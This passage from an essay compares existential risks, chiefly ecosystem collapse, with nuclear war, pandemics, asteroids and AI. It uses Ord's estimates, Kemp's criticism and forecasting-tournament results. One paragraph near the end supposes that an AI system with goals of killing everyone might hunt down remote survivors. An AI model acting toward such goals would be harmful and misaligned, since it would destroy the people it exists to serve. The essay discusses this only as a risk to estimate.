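| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
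| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, eruptions and other natural events | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Ecosystem collapse falls mostly under Ord's category of "other environmental damage", which covers biodiversity loss, overpopulation and resource depletion. That category makes up about 0.6% of Ord's estimate of total risk, while AI makes up about 60%.

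Ord's estimates cover more than extinction, because he counts anything that causes "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". His 1 in 1,000 estimate for environmental damage combines extinction with these other outcomes, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower, possibly much lower.

Ord warns that his figures show only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. The post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argues that even this is too confident, because the order of magnitude itself may be wrong. Its author also suspects that 1 in 1,000 is too high for environmental damage, but admits to having no real argument for that. It seems odd that the figure equals the one for nuclear war, for which researchers have at least modelled how billions could die. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes Ord as treating environmental damage as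 a source of unknown threats, so the figure may allow for threats nobody has thought of yet.

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said none of his estimates had changed enough to require new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he thought some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it. He did not reassess the risk from other environmental damage.

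Ord thinks nuclear risk has risen because Russia invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in early 2026, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for arms reduction work had stopped funding it. He also said he knew of no scientific pathway by which a war with today's arsenals would kill everyone, so his 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war, too, is partly an allowance for the unknown.

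His case on climate change is that emissions are no longer following the worst of the four pathways scientists used for their projections, and that the IPCC has narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The IPCC gives a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies in the new range, and a 95% chance that it is below 5°C. If the true figure is as likely to be above the new range as below it, the chance of more than 4.5°C is between 5% and 17%. Luke Kemp's figure of 18%, which he uses to argue that extreme warming is disturbingly likely, looks slightly too high.

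Kemp is also less reassured about emissions. He agrees that cheap renewable energy has made the worst pathway less likely, but cites a study that put the chance of emissions exceeding that pathway at more than 35% if economies grow quickly. Countries' current plans imply less than 3°C of warming by 2100, which fits Ord's view better.

### Kemp's criticism

Kemp calls Ord's precise figure for climate change "largely baseless". His first reason is that Ord answered a different question, whether the Earth would become uninhabitable, and gave little weight to indirect effects such as war. That makes Ord's figure poorly supported, but it doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

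His second reason is that even the best forecasters are not very accurate on clearly defined questions more than a year ahead, so nobody should trust a forecast for a century. This applies equally to Ord's figures for AI and pandemics. Kemp accepts this, writing that nobody knows whether any of the suspected causes, ecological or not, could lead to extinction.

That answer is honest but hard to use. A government with a fixed budget has to divide its money between soil, vaccines and arms control, which means making a rough judgement about the risks even if it never writes one down. Critics can at least challenge a written number. In *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, Fodor (2020) challenged Ord's numbers for AI and pandemics, and put the existential risk from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%, 20,000 times lower than Ord's figure. Such a wide gap between two people who had studied the subject supports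 Kemp's view that these numbers have little basis.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to try to improve on one person's judgement. The 169 participants included 80 "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions about the near future, and 89 experts, mostly on the dangers in question. They first made their own forecasts, then discussed them within their own group and later in mixed teams.

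The institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, because nobody will know for decades whether forecasts about 2100 are right. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it also rewards them for knowing what the group believes, even if the group is wrong.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction, even though a group of several thousand people might recover.

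The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from any cause by 2100. Experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war. Experts on AI put the chance that it would cause extinction at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

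*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate hardly narrowed these gaps, despite prizes for good arguments. People who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for disease and nuclear war. These are very different dangers, so part of the disagreement may be about how dangerous the world is in general.

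The experts were also an unusual sample. According to readers' comments on the announcement, about 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about extinction. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have taken the subject most seriously.

Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave a risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants would be less affected because they were more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

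### Whether anyone asked about ecosystem collapse

The organisers' call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war as the main subjects. The climate questions covered topics such as global temperature and clean energy. The published estimates of catastrophe and extinction cover AI, nuclear war, disease and natural events, but not climate change or ecosystem collapse.

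Subtraction is probably not a reliable way to work out the missing figure. The superforecasters' estimates for the named causes of catastrophe add up to about 8%, and their estimate for all causes was 9.05%, which would leave about 1% for everything else. For extinction, the named causes add up to 0.47% and the total was 1%, which would leave 0.53%. That would mean superforecasters thought unnamed causes were more likely than AI to kill everyone, which is hard to believe.

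The subtraction fails because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose one forecaster gives war a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and disease none, a second gives disease 3% and war none, and a third gives both zero. The median is zero for war and zero for disease, but the median total is 3%, because two of the three forecasters put the total risk at 3%. The gap doesn't represent risk from a third cause, since none of the forecasters included one.

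Even if the organisers had asked about ecosystem collapse, their definition of a catastrophe would have excluded most of the danger. It requires 10% of humanity to die within five years, or about 166 million people a year. A famine that killed a billion people evenly over 30 years would not count, because it would kill 33 million a year, or about 2% of humanity in any five-year period. A forecaster could expect a billion people to die from failing ecosystems and truthfully give a very low probability of "catastrophe". The definition in *Climate Endgame* suits ecosystems much better because it lets losses build up over decades.

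### How the early forecasts turned out

In 2025 the institute checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the full results, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises them.

Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this result a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four tests of AI, experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

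Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake on green technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 600,000. The actual figure was about 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. These errors are probably a reason for caution about hoping that new technology will arrive in time to replace failing ecosystem services.

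Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a forecast that assumed no change or one that extended the recent trend. Combining everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but still not clearly better than extending the trend. These results give some support to Kemp's doubts about long-range forecasting.

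The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found no link between people's accuracy on the early questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe or extinction. The experts' better record on AI is a reason to take their view of it more seriously, but it does not show that their 3% estimate is right.

The forecasts for AI are also old, since participants stopped updating them in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, participants considered a world with faster progress, in which by 2070 cheap AI could do any human work or had transformed society to a similar degree. The median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among experts, according to an account of the AI results by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar.

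Researchers in the field give similar or higher figures. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. Others think such outcomes are very unlikely. The risk from AI is therefore very uncertain, but in most of these estimates it is well above the risk from any other single cause.

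*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for forecasts of biological disasters, but warns that this does not make the forecasts correct. It seems fair to treat the tournament's forecasts for the other hazards the same way, at least until better ones are available.

### The hazards side by side

The table gives superforecasters' medians for the period to 2100 unless otherwise noted. The asteroid figures cover a century and come from astronomy. A blank cell means there is no usable estimate.

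| Hazard | Deaths in a severe case | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of extinction | Time to respond | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Over 5 billion, mostly from famine | 4% | 0.074% | Minutes to days before the bombs, months before the worst hunger | Fair on deaths, though scientists dispute the smoke; poor on the chance of war |
| Engineered pandemic | | 0.8% | 0.01% | Weeks to months | Poor; mostly judgement |
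| Natural pandemic | 83–415 million, if as deadly as the 1918 influenza | 1% | 0.0018% | Weeks to months | Good on past outbreaks, fair on future ones |
| Asteroid over 1 km wide | Possibly everyone, if it is 10 km wide | At most 0.0008% | Below 0.0008% | Years or decades for a tracked asteroid | Good on impacts, fair on deaths |
| AI | Possibly everyone | 2.1% (AI experts: 12%) | 0.38% (AI experts: 3%) | Unknown | Poor; judgement, with no precedent |
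| Ecosystem collapse | 1.4 million a year from losing all pollinators; nothing for a wider collapse | | | About ten years for reefs, decades or longer for large forests | Good on the decline of ecosystems, poor on deaths |

The last row omits Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 because it covers more than ecosystems and more than extinction. Nobody has estimated the risk from ecosystem collapse as astronomers have for asteroids, or even as forecasters have for AI, so the blanks do not mean that the risk is small.

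Dividing the extinction column by the catastrophe column gives a rough idea of how often forecasters expect a global catastrophe to end in extinction. The result is about 2% for nuclear war, a little over 1% for engineered pandemics and about 0.2% for natural pandemics. For AI, it is 18% among superforecasters and 25% among experts.

A war or a disease can kill billions and still leave people in remote places alive, whereas an AI system with the goal of killing everyone, or with goals that gave no weight to human survival, might go on to kill them too. Some forecasters doubted this, arguing that AI would have little reason to hunt down the about 2 million people who live in the Sahara or the perhaps 10,000 in tribes that avoid contact with outsiders.

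Ecosystem collapse is probably similar to war and disease in this respect. If 2% of global catastrophes caused by failing ecosystems ended in extinction, the chance of such a catastrophe would have to be about 5% for the chance of extinction to reach 1 in 1,000. That is slightly higher than the chance the superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe. The 2% comes from a different hazard, so this calculation only illustrates what a given claim about extinction would require.

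Remote places would be a less reliable refuge from ecosystem collapse than from nuclear war. In a nuclear war, a tribe in the Amazon would be safer than a city because it does not depend on trade, but it depends directly on the forest and would be at risk if the forest collapsed. Communities that grow their own food and are spread across several climates would be better protected than people who are only remote.

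### How ecosystem collapse differs

The main uncertainty about nuclear war is whether it will happen. If it did, researchers could estimate roughly how many people would go hungry, provided they knew how much smoke had risen. The effects of ecosystem collapse are harder to estimate. Coral reefs are already dying around the world and several other large ecosystems are in decline, but nobody can say how many people will die as a result.

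A single probability for "ecosystem collapse" would combine the near-certain loss of many reefs with the far less likely failure of harvests on several continents. Separate probabilities for specific food losses over a stated number of years would help planners much more.

Ecosystem collapse is slow, so people would have more time to respond than in most of the other disasters. A missile arrives too soon after launch for anyone to breed new crops. Pandemics also leave little time. Ord notes that scientists had several Covid vaccines ready within a year, when the previous record for any vaccine was ten years, but the disease had already spread everywhere by then. A government that learns that a forest may take 50 years to collapse has far longer to act.

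But people may not use the time a slow collapse gives them. Ord had expected a clear danger to unite humanity, but concluded from Covid that such unity lasts a few months before old divisions return. If an ecosystem takes 50 years to fail, governments would have to keep working on it through perhaps ten elections. People also get used to early damage easily, and by the time the harm is obvious it may be impossible to reverse.

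Kemp also argues that most measures to prevent ecological disaster are worth taking anyway. He cites an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels caused about 10.2 million deaths in 2012, so replacing those fuels would save many lives even if the climate turned out to be less sensitive than scientists think. He adds that this is not true of measures against most other global risks. It is true of some, however. Cleaning the air in schools and offices, which Ord recommends to prevent pandemics, would also reduce colds and flu every winter.

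ÓhÉigeartaigh's review concludes that pollution, soil erosion, deforestation and the exhaustion of resources could leave global civilisation considerably less resilient, but that a direct link to full extinction "appears implausible". The evidence from food and fossils supports much the same conclusion about extinction. Even a moderate fall in harvests could still kill many of the people who are already short of food.

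Ecosystem collapse might contribute most to extinction risk through the risks listed in other rows of the table. If two nuclear powers went to war over a failing river, forecasters would count the deaths under nuclear war. Suppose that food and water shortages raised the chance of a nuclear catastrophe from 4% to 5%. That extra percentage point would exceed the superforecasters' whole estimate for engineered pandemics. If such a catastrophe remained just as likely to lead to extinction, the probability of extinction from nuclear war would rise from 0.074% to about 0.093%. Nobody has measured how much shortages would add, and it can't be calculated by adding up the table's rows.
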